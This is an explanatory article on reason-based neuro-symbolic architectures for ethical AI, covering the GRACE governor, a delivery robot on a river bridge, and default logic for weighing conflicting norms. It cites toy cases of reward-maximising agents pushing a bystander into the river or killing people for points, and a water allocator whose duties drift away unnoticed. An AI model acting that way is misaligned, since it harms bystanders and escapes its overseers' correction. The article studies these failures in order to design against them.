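# Reason-based neuro-symbolic architectures for ethical AI

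## Why moral reasoning is separated from goal pursuit

In a reason-based neuro-symbolic architecture for AI, a neural network perceives the surroundings and picks actions that serve the system's task, while a separate symbolic component works out from stated facts and norms what the system must, may or must not do. The idea belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy whose researchers try to build machines that treat people in morally acceptable ways. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposed one such design, GRACE, which grew out of earlier work on agents that learn by trial and error.

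*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents a toy problem in which a robot must carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about the area, and if the robot bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall in. People also occasionally fall in by accident, and anyone in the water soon drowns unless the robot rescues them. The robot's goal is to deliver the package, but it also ought to avoid collisions on the bridge and stop the delivery to rescue anyone who is drowning. Designers disagree about which part of the system should handle these two moral demands.

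### Networks, symbols and their combination

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can tell a photograph of a swimmer from one of a floating log. The concept "swimmer" is spread over many continuous values rather than stored in a single weight, which *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) calls a distributed representation. The paper lists long-standing complaints about such networks: small hostile changes to the input can cause errors, the outputs are hard to explain, and the networks need a lot of data and computing power. Networks have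 become far more capable since 2020, but an engineer still cannot simply read the reasons for a decision off the weights.

A symbolic reasoner works with discrete symbols, one identifier per concept, and with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. From "a person is in the water" and "if a person is in the water, rescue that person", it derives "rescue that person", and an engineer can print out every step. Symbolic programs also extrapolate exactly. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give the example of f(x) = x, which holds for every x once it is written as a symbolic rule, while learned systems tend to perform worse outside the range of their training data. However, someone has to supply the symbols. Commonsense knowledge is approximate and hard to write down, and a machine that has only a grid of pixels cannot apply a rule about people in water.

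Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, but they differ in how tightly they join the two. Some designers write logical statements into the network's loss function, the error measure that training reduces, so that the logic shapes the weights. Others keep the network and the reasoner as separate programs that exchange messages. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb, who have worked on both, see scientific value in tight integration but accept that the looser hybrid is often the practical choice. Moral norms give another reason for loose coupling, because a norm absorbed into the weights is no longer a sentence that a hospital's ethics board can read and strike out.

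### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent, in the sense that matters here, perceives, decides and acts in a repeating cycle. Jahn and colleagues write the cycle as two equations:

b_t = u(b_{t-1}, o_t)

a_t = π(b_t)

At time t the agent receives an observation o_t. The function u combines it with the previous internal state b_{t-1} to give a new state b_t, and the policy π maps that state to an action a_t. For the delivery robot, o_t could be a camera frame, b_t a map showing everyone's position, and a_t one step south. For a chatbot, b_t holds the conversation so far and a_t is the next piece of text. A primitive action is a single step the system can execute directly, such as moving one square or calling a number.

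Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain the policy π. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that a reward function computes from the current state, the action and the state that follows. Negative rewards serve as penalties. By trial and error, the agent looks for a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. Because only the total matters, the optimal policy may include actions with negative rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe such actions as bad locally but good globally.

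That is harmless when the bad step is a detour. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 for each time step, and loses 5 for knocking a person into the river. If someone is going to block the bridge for six more steps, waiting loses 6 points and pushing loses 5, so the optimal policy is to push. The engineer can raise the penalty for a collision to 100. Now the robot waits, but (ignoring the time penalty) it also stays on the shore whenever the chance of a collision exceeds one in ten, because the expected penalty is then greater than the 10 points for delivery. That may be the right amount of caution, but a later reader can't tell from the number 100 whether anybody thought so. Dargasz adds that teaching ethics through rewards pulls a design towards consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts only by their outcomes.

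### Rules written in, behaviour learned

Before reinforcement learning took hold, machine ethics relied mainly on rules written by people. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) covers 49 papers describing 48 machines and sorts them by a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. In a top-down system, people translate existing moral knowledge, such as an ethical theory or a professional code, into rules the machine can apply. In a bottom-up system, the machine learns its behaviour from labelled examples or rewards. Hybrids combine the two. Most of the 48 machines were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids.

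Many early builders chose written rules because they make behaviour predictable. But if a machine must follow a rule strictly, every exception requires an amendment, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the rule becomes extremely long. Rules can also conflict, as "Never push anyone off the bridge" and "rescue the drowning" do when the only way to a drowning person leads past someone on a narrow bridge. Ranking rules in advance is difficult and assumes that the designers have thought of all of them. With bottom-up learning, designers don't have to list the rules, but they need consistently labelled data, and the machine may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those it trained on.

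The balance has since moved towards learning. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*, found that the number of reinforcement learning papers rose steadily from 2020 and was highest in 2023, and that this work tends to follow no particular moral theory. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still sorts methods for language models into the same three categories, and its bottom-up example is Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million human moral judgments. However, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, warn that whether a system counts as bottom-up or hybrid can depend on who is classifying it.

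Reason-based architectures are hybrids like GenEth, an older system that learned explicit rules from ethics experts' judgments on medical cases. The norms stay readable, and corrections add to their content. The newer designs differ from GenEth in the kind of norm they store.

### What a normative reason is

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. The fact that someone is drowning is a reason to try to rescue them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. Both reasons are pro tanto, meaning each has some force but a stronger reason can outweigh it. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason defeats the other, one may tell it or not.

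The reasons that favour an action (normative reasons) can differ from the reasons for which someone acts (motivating reasons). A finance minister may introduce a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity or because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but only the first reason favours the tax. Similarly, a robot may pull people out of a river because rescues earn points, and its behaviour will look right as long as the points happen to match the danger people are in.

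A case that Knoks and Slavkovik take from the philosopher Peter Singer shows the difference between a reason and a rule. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and a child is drowning. You are required to save the child. "Required" is a verdict, which means it takes into account everything relevant about the situation and has no degrees. A strict rule, "keep your promises", also yields a verdict, but here it is the wrong one, so the rule's author must add an exception. Treating the promise as a reason requires no exception. The child's danger outweighs the promise, but the promise still counts, which helps to explain why you feel you should apologise to your friend afterwards.

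Values also differ from reasons. Words such as "good" and "better" grade actions and outcomes, and Knoks and Slavkovik complain that writers on AI overuse the ambiguous word "value". A company that lists "safety" among its values still has to specify which facts a machine should look for, such as that there is a child in the water. Such a fact is a reason because it stands in favour of a particular action.

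A reward is a number attached to an action in a state, and Knoks and Slavkovik see two obstacles to treating it as a reason. Several reasons usually bear on the same act, some for and some against, but the standard set-up supplies only one number. Reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, which cannot always be added together as numbers can. Maximising reward also involves no check on what the reward is for. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a 2016 toy problem in which an agent does not know whether baking cakes or killing people is the ethical act. The optimal policy is to ask first and, if the answer is killing, to kill three people for a reward of 3. Some designers give the agent a list of rewards, one for each value, ranked by importance. This makes room for different kinds of moral consideration, but the ranking never changes, and most philosophers hold that a promise can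 matter less than someone's welfare in one situation and more in another.

Engineers have a practical motive for preferring reason-based systems. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that people dying without a doctor is a reason to donate to Doctors Without Borders, even though the utilitarian will cite the bad consequences and the Kantian will cite human dignity. Jahn and colleagues argue that a reason-based system therefore does not depend on a single agreed ethical truth. They are right up to a point, but hard cases depend on how much each fact counts, and people agree less readily on that than on which facts count.

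Philosophers also dispute whether facts that nobody could know count as reasons for or against an action. In Judith Thomson's example, flipping a light switch will badly burn the neighbour through a freak coincidence. In practice, builders of machines have to side with those who restrict reasons to what the agent can know, because a system can reason only from facts it detects.

### The flattening problem

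Jahn and colleagues argue that most current designs use the single function π to pursue the goal, respect the norms and settle how the two fit together, all in one step. They call this the flattening problem. Their philosophical objection is that agents face several kinds of "ought" (moral, legal, prudential, instrumental) that can't be reduced to one scale, so a single optimisation target misdescribes the task, even if the target has several dimensions. They also argue that the approach has four engineering drawbacks.

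When a single policy π handles both moral norms and navigation, its decisions are opaque. If the delivery robot halts before the bridge, an observer cannot tell whether it has stopped for a person or a puddle, because both considerations went into the same weights. The robot's moral behavior is also brittle. A norm that exists only as a tendency within π may fail in unfamiliar surroundings, so a robot trained on people who fall from bridges may pass by someone who has fallen from a boat. People who object to the robot's conduct have no stated norm to dispute or revise. Verification is very hard because an inspector who wants to certify only that the robot never pushes anyone must examine the entire policy, including navigation.

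GRACE replaces the policy π with three modules. The first derives the permitted types of action, the second chooses an action that serves the goal, and the third checks that action before it runs. Jahn and colleagues support this change with arguments and with worked examples about a hypothetical AI therapist. They have not measured the four drawbacks, and they leave for later work how much the separation reduces task performance.

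Some of these problems have causes other than flattening. A policy for a tiny grid world can be a single flat table and still be legible, and a separate moral module built as a neural network would be as opaque as the original policy. The argument therefore requires the moral component to be symbolic as well as separate. Even then, some brittleness remains, because a neural network still has to detect that there is a person in the water.

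Using separate policies for goals and morality is also not enough if the moral policy has no standard of its own. In a 2019 experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues, Pac-Man had one policy for scoring points and another, learned from demonstrations, for sparing the ghosts. A third component switched between them. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned rewards behind the second policy mix ordinary game payoffs with the penalty for eating ghosts. The system therefore has no purely moral measure for judging its behaviour.

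### The case for a single policy

Many researchers would keep π as a single policy. On their view, moral good is one more goal that designers can write into the reward function and the agent can learn to pursue through standard training. Knoks and Slavkovik call this "a sensible line of thought" before they criticise it, and it has strengths. Moral situations involve uncertainty. The shape in the river may be a person or a log, the rescue may or may not succeed, and the package may contain a book or somebody's insulin. A single learned policy can weigh all these possibilities together and adjust gradually as their probabilities change. It can also pick up considerations that nobody thought to write down. If a symbolic module receives only "person in water: yes", the probability is lost, and the module that chooses the action cannot recover it unless designers build a second channel. Dargasz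 discusses the objection that the reason-based framework itself neglects consequences and their probabilities.

GRACE does not fully separate moral reasoning from goal pursuit. In one of the therapist cases, a patient announces a plan to self-harm and asks the system not to intervene. One norm requires reporting a foreseeable risk of harm, another requires following the patient's expressed wishes, and the stored priorities rank neither above the other. The moral module therefore passes both options on as permitted, and the learned module chooses between them. It may draw on its own estimates of how real the danger is and how likely an intervention is to succeed. The neural network thus makes the hardest moral choice in the example. Unlike a single policy, however, the system records the conflict explicitly, so a reviewer can see which two norms clashed and add the missing priority for future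 cases.

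## How the parts of such a system fit together

### The layout of the bridge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, model the bridge problem as a grid world, a map of square tiles where events happen in discrete steps. Land runs along the northern and southern edges, with the river and its bridge in between. The robot starts on a random tile in the north and has to reach a random tile in the south. It has six primitive actions: moving one tile north, south, east or west, staying idle, and pulling a person out of an adjacent water tile. If the robot steps onto a bridge tile where someone is standing, that person falls into the nearest water.

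A morally relevant fact is a statement about the situation that can serve as the premise of a moral rule. Two such facts can hold on this map: a person is on the bridge, or a person is in the water. The first is a reason to wait, and the second is a reason to attempt a rescue. If both hold, and the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water, the robot can't both wait and attempt the rescue. Baum and colleagues leave open which choice is right and require only that good reasons support whatever the robot does.

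Dargasz turned the scenario into a configurable simulation. Most of the test maps measure seven tiles by seven, and people follow fixed routes. The experimenter sets where people may fall, how likely they are to fall, how likely a collision is to push them in, and how long they take to drown. At each step the robot receives a list of its own position and those of the water tiles and the people. By default the list leaves out how long a person in the water has left before drowning.

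### One time step through GRACE

GRACE stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt". In place of the single policy a_t = π(b_t), Jahn and colleagues write three equations:

Φ_perm = MM(o_t; b_MM)

a_prop = DMM(Φ_perm, o_t; b_DMM)

a_t = Guard(a_prop, Φ_perm, o_t; b_G)

MM is the Moral Module and DMM is the Decision-Making Module. All three modules receive the observation o_t, and the symbol after each semicolon is the module's internal state. The Moral Module's state includes the reason theory, which is the stored set of moral rules with a priority order among them. Φ_perm is the set of permitted action types, a_prop is the proposed action, and a_t is the action the robot finally takes.

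An action type is a morally meaningful description of behaviour, such as "rescue the person" (called a "macro action type" in the GRACE paper). Many sequences of primitive actions can fit one description, and a single step south may be part of a rescue, a delivery or both. The moral rules therefore don't have to mention tiles, and the Moral Module doesn't have to choose the individual movements.

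Suppose the robot stands just north of the bridge, someone is standing on the first bridge tile, and nobody is in the water. The Moral Module extracts the fact "a person is on the bridge", applies its rules, and sends the set {avoid pushing anyone off the bridge} to the other two modules. It can also send the facts and rules it used as a justification. Jahn and colleagues make this optional but recommend it, because an agent that gets only refusals has to do a lot of work to find out what was wrong with its proposals.

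The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, here a trained delivery network. It receives the observation and the permitted types, then proposes a primitive action. A good module would estimate how likely each step is to fit a permitted type and balance that against progress towards the goal. Suppose this one balances them badly and proposes "south", the shortest way. The Guard checks whether a step south from this tile can be part of a permitted type of behaviour. It can't, so the Guard returns an empty result, which calls the Decision-Making Module again. The module then proposes "idle", the Guard passes it, and the robot waits.

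If a swimmer on the far side of the bridge also needs rescue, and the Moral Module ranks rescue above waiting, as in Baum and colleagues' example, it sends {rescue the person}. The Decision-Making Module proposes "south", and the Guard allows the same step it blocked before, even though the bystander ends up in the river.

The Guard tests proposals only against Φ_perm, the set issued by the Moral Module, so it can catch mistakes by the Decision-Making Module but not by the Moral Module. If the observation omits a drowning swimmer, none of the three modules can take the swimmer into account, and the Guard will approve a delivery that leaves the person to drown. The stored Φ_perm helps locate a fault afterwards. When a moral advisor (a person, committee or program that corrects the system and states the reason) objects that the robot should have rescued someone, the Moral Module compares the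 complaint with the set it issued. If "rescue" was absent, the Moral Module made the mistake. If it was present, the Decision-Making Module departed from the set and the Guard failed to stop it.

The Guard passes any action that fits at least one permitted type. This works when the types are alternatives, as when the therapy assistant may either report a danger or respect the patient's wish, but it can fail when several duties apply at once. Suppose the swimmer is close to the robot's own shore while someone else crosses the bridge. The robot can and should both rescue the swimmer and avoid pushing anyone. If Φ_perm lists these duties separately, standing idle satisfies the second, so the Guard lets the robot idle while the swimmer drowns. The earlier design by Baum and colleagues avoids this by keeping only actions that fit every duty in the chosen set. GRACE could do the same if the Moral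 Module joined compatible duties into one formula, but the paper doesn't say that it does.

### How much of GRACE exists

So far GRACE consists of the architecture paper and two proof-of-concept programs, "rbama" for reinforcement learning and "guardiance" for language models, which Dargasz released in January 2026. Jahn and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. They are developing a fuller implementation as an open-source toolbox, and they plan to measure the computing overhead, how reliably agents follow the norms, and how well the system uses advice from real human overseers.

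The name "rbama" comes from the reason-based artificial moral agents in Dargasz's thesis, whose parts fit together a little differently, with no loop of proposal and rejection. When the reasoning unit derives a duty to rescue, a separate rescue network takes control. If it derives a duty not to push anyone, the delivery network stays in control, but a bridge-guarding network removes the risky moves. The thesis still offers the best available evidence on the effects of separating the parts, because Dargasz swapped some of them and counted the outcomes.

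### A governor around a learned agent

In GRACE, a symbolic component surrounds a learned agent and controls which of its actions are carried out. The roboticist Ronald Arkin named this arrangement in machine ethics in the late 2000s, when he designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. Arkin's governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons. It allows the robot to fire only if an obligation requires the attack and no prohibition drawn from the laws of war or the rules of engagement applies. The Guard in GRACE occupies the same position, though Jahn and colleagues don't cite Arkin.

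Neufeld and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2021 with a "normative supervisor", which removes forbidden actions from a learning agent's options according to a fixed base of norms. Baum and colleagues replaced this fixed base with a reason theory that starts empty and grows through correction. Dargasz adds that the supervisor can only forbid actions, whereas a reason-based agent can also derive a duty to act, such as a duty to pull a swimmer out of the water.

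Almost any part of GRACE can in principle be replaced. Jahn and colleagues require only that the Moral Module reason explicitly and formally. The Decision-Making Module can be nearly any agent, and according to one caption, GRACE can contain it without changing it. The main text, however, describes the module as an adapted version of the original agent, with added parts that use the permitted types. Some adaptation seems necessary, because a delivery network that ignored Φ_perm could keep proposing "south" after every rejection, and the system would need a fallback to end the loop.

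Dargasz's tests show that some parts are easier to replace than others. In one test, Dargasz moved the spot where people fell into the water from the southern shore to a bridge. The old rescue network kept heading for the original spot and made 99 rescues over 1,000 test runs, against a reported count of 396 people who needed rescuing. Dargasz then trained a new rescue network for 7,000 episodes and swapped it in without changing anything else. Rescues rose to 417, a clear improvement, though the exact success rate is uncertain because this exceeds the reported number of people in need.

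The other test had two bridges, with a person always standing on the left one. The delivery network learned to use the right bridge. Dargasz then moved the person to the right bridge, and the robot pushed them off 438 times in 1,000 runs, because the bridge-guarding network had not learned that the right bridge could be dangerous. Retraining the bridge-guarding network reduced the pushes to zero. But the delivery network still headed for the bridge that was now closed to it, and the robot wandered about and ended up in the water. It delivered the package in only 586 of 1,000 runs. Deliveries returned to 1,000 only after Dargasz also retrained the delivery network with the new guard in place.

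An engineer can change a norm without retraining, but the robot may not work afterward. According to Dargasz, an agent that learns the duty to rescue needs one new network, while an agent that learns the duty not to push people needs a new bridge-guarding network and probably a retrained delivery network, since its old route may now be off limits. Working out which networks a change affects is difficult, but it is easy to tell which part has failed. A robot that stalls in front of a closed bridge has a navigation problem, and one that pushes people although its stored rules forbid it has a problem in the guard. Why a particular network fails remains a guess. For example, Dargasz writes that the old rescue network had "most likely" learned the path to the old spot.

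Parts are easier to replace when the interface between them is strict. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) proposes a governor-like design for industrial robots that addresses safety, not ethics. In its example of a robot that fastens screws, a neural component describes the scene as a list of facts in a fixed format, and a planner checks every plan against explicit rules before the robot moves. Engineers can replace the neural component with another kind because the planner still receives the same format. The maximum torque, 0.6 newton metres in the example, is stored in a table. If screws keep jamming, the system can suggest lowering it to 0.55, and a human expert reviews the change. If the torque spikes while the robot is working, the robot reverses, realigns and tries again, and calls for help if that fails. This design is also still a proposal,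 and an ethical requirement such as a duty of care is much harder to put in a table than a torque limit.

### Norms that shape training

Designers can also use norms during training and leave them out of the running system. Dargasz built such an agent for comparison, following a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. It has one network and three rewards, for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. An algorithm calculates an "ethical weight", a multiplier just large enough that the best policy always puts the moral rewards first, and the network is then trained on the weighted sum of the rewards.

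In the version of its training environment with the dangerous spot on the shore, the rival rescued all 877 people who fell in, pushed nobody, and made every delivery. After Dargasz moved the spot, it rescued 61 of 791. None of its parts could be swapped, so Dargasz recalculated the ethical weight, which rose from 1.95 to 2.2, and trained a new network for 30,000 episodes. The new agent rescued all 817 people in its test.

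Repairing the modular agent took 7,000 episodes, compared with 30,000 for the rival agent, but its three networks had initially needed 60,000 episodes in total for the shore version, twice as many as the rival. Dargasz concedes that training on more varied maps might have made these particular repairs to the modular agent's networks unnecessary, and the same could be true of a single-network agent trained by a different method.

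When the person moved from the left bridge to the right one, the rival single-network system pushed people 195 times in 1,000 runs and completed only 477 deliveries. Its moral and practical behaviour had both failed, and because one network produced both, there was no separate component to inspect for the cause. Dargasz suggests that training on all the goals at once had fitted the policy too closely to the situations it had seen.

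A symbolic component can supply the training signal. *AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023) combines reinforcement learning with judging agents that reach their verdicts by argumentation, which relates the arguments for and against a conclusion to each other. Such a judge can be fully readable, but what a network learns from it is stored in the network's weights. If the judge's verdicts about promises change, for example, the network must be retrained.

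Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, plans a two-level system with a slow teacher and a fast student. The teacher draws up a "moral map" of a situation, rules out arguments below a universal moral threshold, weighs the rest, and produces a justified decision. The student learns to approximate these decisions and acts when there is no time to deliberate. In Yaacov's example, a care robot has a confused patient who is fighting off essential treatment. Deliberation that draws on several moral theories leads to a combination of light sedation, gentle guidance without force, and reassurance. The student would have to produce a similar response in seconds.

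Yaacov's proposal is a conceptual blueprint that relies entirely on language models, so it has no symbolic reasoner that could prove a conclusion from stated rules. The student also can't justify its actions. Yaacov wants the teacher to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards, but the teacher can only explain why an action would be right, and the student may have chosen it because of a superficial resemblance to a training case. If the student sedates Mr Johnson too heavily, a fluent explanation from the teacher could hide the failure. In GRACE, by contrast, the Moral Module's reasoning comes before the action and limits it. Yaacov's student must also be retrained whenever a moral threshold is revised.

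### Norms inside the objective

Logic and learning can be joined more tightly still, by placing the norms in the quantity that the system optimises. Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, come close to this. Their agent minimises "expected free energy", roughly the surprise it expects when it compares its predictions with what it will observe. To make this ethical, they add up the expected free energy of every agent concerned and a term for the environment:

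G_global = Σ_i E[F_i] + F_env

Here F_i is the free energy of agent i and F_env is ecological uncertainty. Low surprise seems an odd moral goal, since a village that never gets water is perfectly predictable. The method addresses this with a separate function that specifies which outcomes the agent prefers, such as the survival of a community. Much of the moral content is therefore in that function, which somebody has to choose.

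In the paper's worked example, an agent distributes water in a drought. It can give 70% to one community, 30% to another and nothing to a wildlife sanctuary, or it can give them 40%, 40% and 20%. A written norm requires that a community without water today gets some tomorrow. The agent picks the second plan if its G_global is lower, even if that plan conflicts with short-term obligations. But the architecture also has a symbolic layer that is supposed to remove plans that violate ethical principles before the agent compares the options, as a governor would. Lerma and Peñaloza don't explain when a norm removes a plan and when G_global may outweigh the norm, and they report no experiment that would settle this.

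Gradient descent, which trains the network, also gradually adjusts the weights on obligations. An engineer could delete the written water norm, but the other weights would have adapted to its presence, and a new norm would need further training before its weight was meaningful. Wickramarachchi and colleagues also let symbolic constraints influence neural training, but they keep the rules in a separate store and have an expert review changes to it. The water agent has no such review. During a long drought, the weight on the daily water duty could shrink slightly with each update until a community went without water, and no single update would look like a mistake. Lerma and Peñaloza count this adaptability as a strength because a rigid allocator can't respond when conditions change, and freezing the weights to stop the drift would also stop the adaptation.

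## How reasons are written as logic and conflicts are settled

The governor designs that led to GRACE keep their norms as written rules, which can conflict, as the duties to wait and to rescue sometimes do on the bridge. Ordinary deductive logic is poorly suited to such conflicts. Adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so learning that a swimmer is drowning could not cancel a duty to wait. And if two strict rules lead to contradictory conclusions, every statement follows from them, including that the agent has a duty to push people off the bridge.

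In several logics, new information can overturn a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* surveys the main families. Baum and colleagues build on default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. Its basic unit is the default rule, "if X, then normally Y". *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) explains that in Reiter's version, a reasoner who has established X may add Y if certain further statements are consistent with everything believed so far. The reasoner keeps applying rules until no more apply, and the resulting set of beliefs is called an extension.

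One theory can have several extensions. Thomason (2012), in a review titled *Reasons as Defaults*, retells the standard example, in which all we know about Nixon is that he is a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, so in one extension he is a pacifist and in the other he is not.

The book under review was by the philosopher John Horty, who turned default logic into an account of reasons, first in the paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and then at length in 2012. For Horty, a reason is the premise of a default rule that the reasoner uses. The account covers reasons for belief as well as reasons for action. In an example from *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014), the raided garbage and the prints are reasons for thinking that raccoons have been in the back yard.

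### The definitions

A default theory has three parts:

Δ = ⟨W, D, <⟩

W is a set of ordinary statements that the reasoner takes as given. D is a set of default rules, and each rule δ has a premise, Prem(δ), and a conclusion, Conc(δ). The symbol < is the priority order, and δ < δ′ means that δ′ outranks δ. The order can be partial, so some pairs of rules may be unranked.

A scenario S is any subset of D, a candidate list of rules to accept. (The word has nothing to do with a story about what might happen.) Horty sorts the rules by asking what would follow if the reasoner accepted S. With ⊢ for "entails" and ¬ for "not", the definitions are:

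Triggered(S) = {δ in D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}

Conflicted(S) = {δ in D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}

Defeated(S) = {δ in D : some δ′ in Triggered(S) has δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}

A triggered rule is one whose premise holds. A conflicted rule has a conclusion that the accepted rules already contradict. A defeated rule clashes with a triggered rule of higher rank. Binding(S) contains the rules that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated, and S is a proper scenario if

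S = Binding(S)

The reasoner supposes that S is the right set, works out which rules would then be binding, and checks whether the answer is S again. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) points to a circularity in default logic that makes it natural to start with a guess. Whether a rule applies depends on what the reasoner cannot derive, and that depends on which rules apply.

The equation allows circular reasoning. If W is empty and the only rule is "if the bridge is closed, then the bridge is closed", the set containing that rule passes the test, because the rule's conclusion triggers its own premise. A complete definition must also require that the reasoner can reach every premise step by step from W. The robot's rules can't form such loops, since their premises are facts and their conclusions are action types. Some deduction can still be useful, and Dargasz lets W include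 general knowledge such as "if there is a drowning person, there is a person in need", so that a rule about people in need would apply without a separate label.

### Working through the bridge

For the dilemma in which a person on the bridge blocks the only way to the swimmer, the theory is:

W = {bridge, drowning, ¬(wait ∧ rescue)}

δ1: bridge → wait

δ2: drowning → rescue

The last statement in W records that the robot cannot do both. Two rules have four subsets. Both premises are in W, so both rules are triggered in every scenario. If the robot has no priority between the rules, none is ever defeated, and the test comes out like this:

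| Scenario S | Conflicted | Binding(S) | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (no rules) | none | {δ1, δ2} | no |
| {δ1} | δ2 | {δ1} | yes |
| {δ2} | δ1 | {δ2} | yes |
| {δ1, δ2} | δ1 and δ2 | ∅ | no |

Accepting neither rule fails because neither is then conflicted, so both are binding. If the robot accepts only δ1, "wait" together with W entails "not rescue". This makes δ2 conflicted and leaves δ1 as the only binding rule, so the binding set matches the accepted set. The same reasoning applies to accepting only δ2, with the roles reversed. Accepting both rules contradicts W. Everything follows from a contradiction, including "not wait" and "not rescue", so both rules are conflicted and the binding set is empty. The theory therefore has two proper scenarios, one for waiting and one for rescuing.

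Now add the priority δ1 < δ2. Since δ2 is triggered everywhere, outranks δ1 and clashes with it, δ1 is defeated in every row:

| Scenario S | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding(S) | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | δ1 | {δ2} | no |
| {δ1} | δ2 | δ1 | ∅ | no |
| {δ2} | δ1 | δ1 | {δ2} | yes |
| {δ1, δ2} | δ1 and δ2 | δ1 | ∅ | no |

Only {δ2} remains, so the robot must attempt the rescue. In the second row, the robot has accepted δ1, so it regards δ2 as conflicted and doesn't accept it. But δ2 still defeats δ1, because it has higher priority and a defeater only has to be triggered.

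### Why the clash has to be written down

Without ¬(wait ∧ rescue) in W, "wait" and "rescue" are unrelated symbols, and accepting both creates no contradiction. Neither rule is conflicted or defeated, because conflict and defeat both require a contradiction. The priority therefore has no effect, and the only proper scenario is {δ1, δ2}. This result is useless to the robot because no move satisfies both duties. In Baum and colleagues' example, a rescue has to begin with a step south, while waiting allows every primitive action except a step south.

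The program therefore checks for conflicts before it reasons. For each action type, it has a list of the primitive actions that could begin that type of action from the robot's current tile. If the lists for a set of triggered duties share no action, the program adds to W the statement that the robot cannot fulfil them all. The same two facts can create a dilemma on one tile but not on another. For example, when the swimmer is near the robot's own shore, both rules bind and the priority order is not needed. Baum and colleagues assume the lists are given and call learning them an open problem.

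### A rule that loses can still defeat others

A defeater only has to be triggered, which can have odd results once there are three rules. In an example from Jahn and colleagues, a therapy patient announces a plan to self-harm and asks the system not to intervene. The system has a duty to report the risk and a duty to follow the patient's wishes, and neither outranks the other. Both outrank a third rule, which protects privacy-sensitive data such as the patient's location.

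All three rules are triggered. Reporting conflicts with the wish and, because it reveals the patient's location, with privacy. One proper scenario contains only the duty to report. The other should contain both the wish and privacy, since a system that stays out of the matter has no reason to tell anyone where the patient is, but by the definitions it contains only the wish. The patient's wish excludes the reporting rule from that scenario, but the rule is still triggered and outranks privacy, so it still defeats privacy. The set of permitted action types in the GRACE paper likewise includes reporting and following the wish, but not protecting the location.

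The obvious repair, letting only accepted rules defeat others, breaks the bridge case. A robot that accepts δ1 does not accept δ2, so nothing would defeat δ1, and {δ1} would be proper again despite the priority. Another approach is to treat priority as an order of application, as in the notation of *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, where one rule comes before another. The reasoner applies the higher-ranked rules first and skips any that contradict what it already has. In the bridge case this still gives "rescue". In the therapy case, if the wish comes first, the reasoner skips reporting and then adds privacy, which is the sensible result. This method and the original one agree on every case with two rules, so a designer who tests only dilemmas between pairs of duties won't notice the difference.

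### Two readings of "ought"

If several proper scenarios remain, it is not obvious what the agent ought to do. Each proper scenario generates an extension, which contains W, the conclusions of the accepted rules, and everything that follows from them. Horty offers two ways to derive duties from extensions. On the conflict account, the agent ought to do Y if at least one extension contains Y, while on the disjunctive account this holds only if every extension contains Y. Baum and colleagues swap the two conditions, and Dargasz repeats the error, but Thomason's summary of Horty's book confirms the version given here. The same choice arises throughout default logic, where *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* calls the permissive option brave reasoning and the strict one cautious reasoning.

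If neither rule has priority in the bridge example, the robot has a duty to wait and a duty to rescue under the conflict account, but no duty to do both at once, because no extension contains both. It also has a duty not to rescue, since the extension that contains "wait" also contains "not rescue". Under the disjunctive account, the robot has neither a separate duty to wait nor one to rescue. It only has a duty to do one or the other, and it does nothing wrong whichever it does. The accounts agree about duties outside the conflict. If a third rule requires the robot to sound an alarm when someone is drowning, both extensions contain the alarm, so the robot has a duty to sound it under either account.

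The conflict account fits the thought that a person who makes a tragic choice has failed someone and owes them something. Many philosophers have argued that an agent cannot have two incompatible duties, all things considered. Horty replies to their arguments one by one. Thomason finds the replies convincing and regards both accounts as viable.

Taken literally, both accounts also yield strange duties. Every extension contains W, and W contains "a person is drowning", so both imply that a person ought to be drowning. The robot avoids this by deriving its duties only from the conclusions of the rules it accepts.

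### Picking at random

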